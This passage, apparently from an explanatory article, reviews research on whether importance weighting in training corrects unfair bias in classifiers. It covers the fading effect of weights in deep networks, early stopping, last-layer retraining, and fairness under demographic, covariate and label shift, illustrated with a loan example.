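Gretton and co-authors found in 2009 that KMM helped most when the model was too simple for the data. The blind model in the loan example is too simple in this sense, because it gives the same score to 120 clean-record applicants who received different decisions. A large neural network with many features may be able to fit every training decision, which would leave no errors for the weights to trade off.

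Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. Differently weighted networks agreed with one another about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

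The reason lies in the usual training loss. For a person whom the model already classifies correctly by a margin $m$, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. A weight of $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)},$$

so weighting has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln w$. For a weight of 256, that is only 5.5. As training continues, the margins keep growing and this fixed reduction matters less and less. In the simple models for which theorists have proved the result, the boundary ends up depending only on where the training examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* is the title of a 2021 paper that reaches a similar conclusion for linear models: if a boundary can separate the classes, the weights affect how fast training converges.

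Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and so keeps the margins from growing without limit, restored some of the effect of importance weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern on the same image dataset. The strength of the fairness correction therefore depends on the L2 penalty, a setting meant for another purpose.

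Another solution is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall as a power of the margin $m$, such as $1/m$, instead of exponentially. With the loss $1/m$, doubling someone's weight has the same effect as halving their margin, however large the margin is. The weights can therefore still influence a network that fits all its training data.

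### Stopping early and retraining the last layer

Two more recent papers identify conditions under which ordinary weights do help. Both papers apply weights to classes rather than sensitive groups, so their evidence about fairness is indirect.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to distinguish the two rare ones. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, training with and without weights leads to the same solution, and the weights only change the order of learning. A developer can therefore keep the benefit of weighting by stopping training before it disappears.

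Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common shortcut in which the developer keeps a large trained network and retrains only its last layer. That layer often has too few adjustable numbers to fit all the retraining data, so weights still work, but the usual ones are too small. If the rarer class has a share $\pi$ of the data, and $\delta$ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

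$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight, which is 4 when $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, but the full formula gives 7. If $\delta$ is above $2\pi$, no weight can equalise the error rates. The derivation assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, but in tests on face photographs the best weight also grew as the retraining data shrank.

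Discarding examples from the larger class is a less efficient solution here. Byrd and Lipton suggested it for large datasets because it changed their networks' predictions, while weighting did not. In Stromberg and colleagues' setting, it also equalised the two classes' error rates, but at a higher level because it left less data to learn from.

An auditor can't tell from a company's training weights whether they affected the model. The weights might have barely changed it, or they might have shifted errors onto a small group. The auditor could find out by comparing the model with a version trained without weights, using the same unweighted test data for both.

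### When the population changes

Even if training weights produce the intended result, that result may not hold for the people the model is later used on. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) reports that the assurances of earlier fairness methods often fail when some subgroups become more or less common. On data about university entrance exams and later student success, the paper's method avoided unfair bias under such shifts, and existing methods did not.

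What survives depends on what changes. If A's and B's shares of all applicants change but each group's own applicants stay the same, the gap between them doesn't move. In the loan example, the old model's overall refusal rate is

$$18\% + 20\% \times (\text{A's share of applicants}),$$

so it rises from 28% to 36% if A grows from half of the applicants to nine-tenths, while the raw gap stays at 20 points.

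Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use this relation to define fairness. A model has no raw gap exactly when its overall rate stays the same for every mix of groups. They combine several blind models trained with different weights. Their guarantees hold even when the future mix is unknown, but they assume that the distribution of features and outcomes within each group stays the same. The bank with several branches would break that assumption, because A's applicants elsewhere have more clean records.

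A change in features can undo equal error rates too. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used German credit records to test two methods that equalise how often a model correctly classifies creditworthy men and women. When the test applicants' features differed from the training applicants', the gap between men and women reappeared, and it generally grew with the size of the shift.

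Rezaei and colleagues call importance weights, the obvious remedy, brittle. If a feature follows a bell curve in both populations, with the same spread but slightly different averages, the ratio of the two curves has no upper limit, and the usual guarantee of bounded error fails. They instead train the model against the worst-case outcomes consistent with the training data. In their tests under covariate shift, this method did better than the alternatives on both prediction and fairness.

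Changes in outcome rates, by contrast, can leave error rates unchanged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) assumes label shift within each group over time. For example, defaults become more common, but defaulters look the same as before. A fixed model's false-alarm and missed-case rates then stay the same in each group, but its refusal rates generally change.

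The lending trial in the previous section can illustrate this. The old model refused 71.4% of A's defaulters and 25% of those who repaid. If A's default rate halves from 28% to 14%, its refusal rate becomes

$$0.14 \times 71.4\% + 0.86 \times 25\% = 31.5\%,$$

down from 38%. If nothing changes in B, the raw gap falls from 20 points to 13.5. The corrected gap falls as well, from 8 points to 5, because fewer of A's applicants with each kind of record now default and the model refuses defaulters more often. The model itself has not changed.

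Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can't keep refusal rates equal before and after such a change unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. They propose estimating the new outcome rates from recent applicants, without waiting to see who repays, and then choosing a separate cut-off for each group. A lender that did this would be using group membership in its decisions, which a blind model can't do. A lender that keeps a blind model needs a new audit whenever default rates move differently in the two groups.
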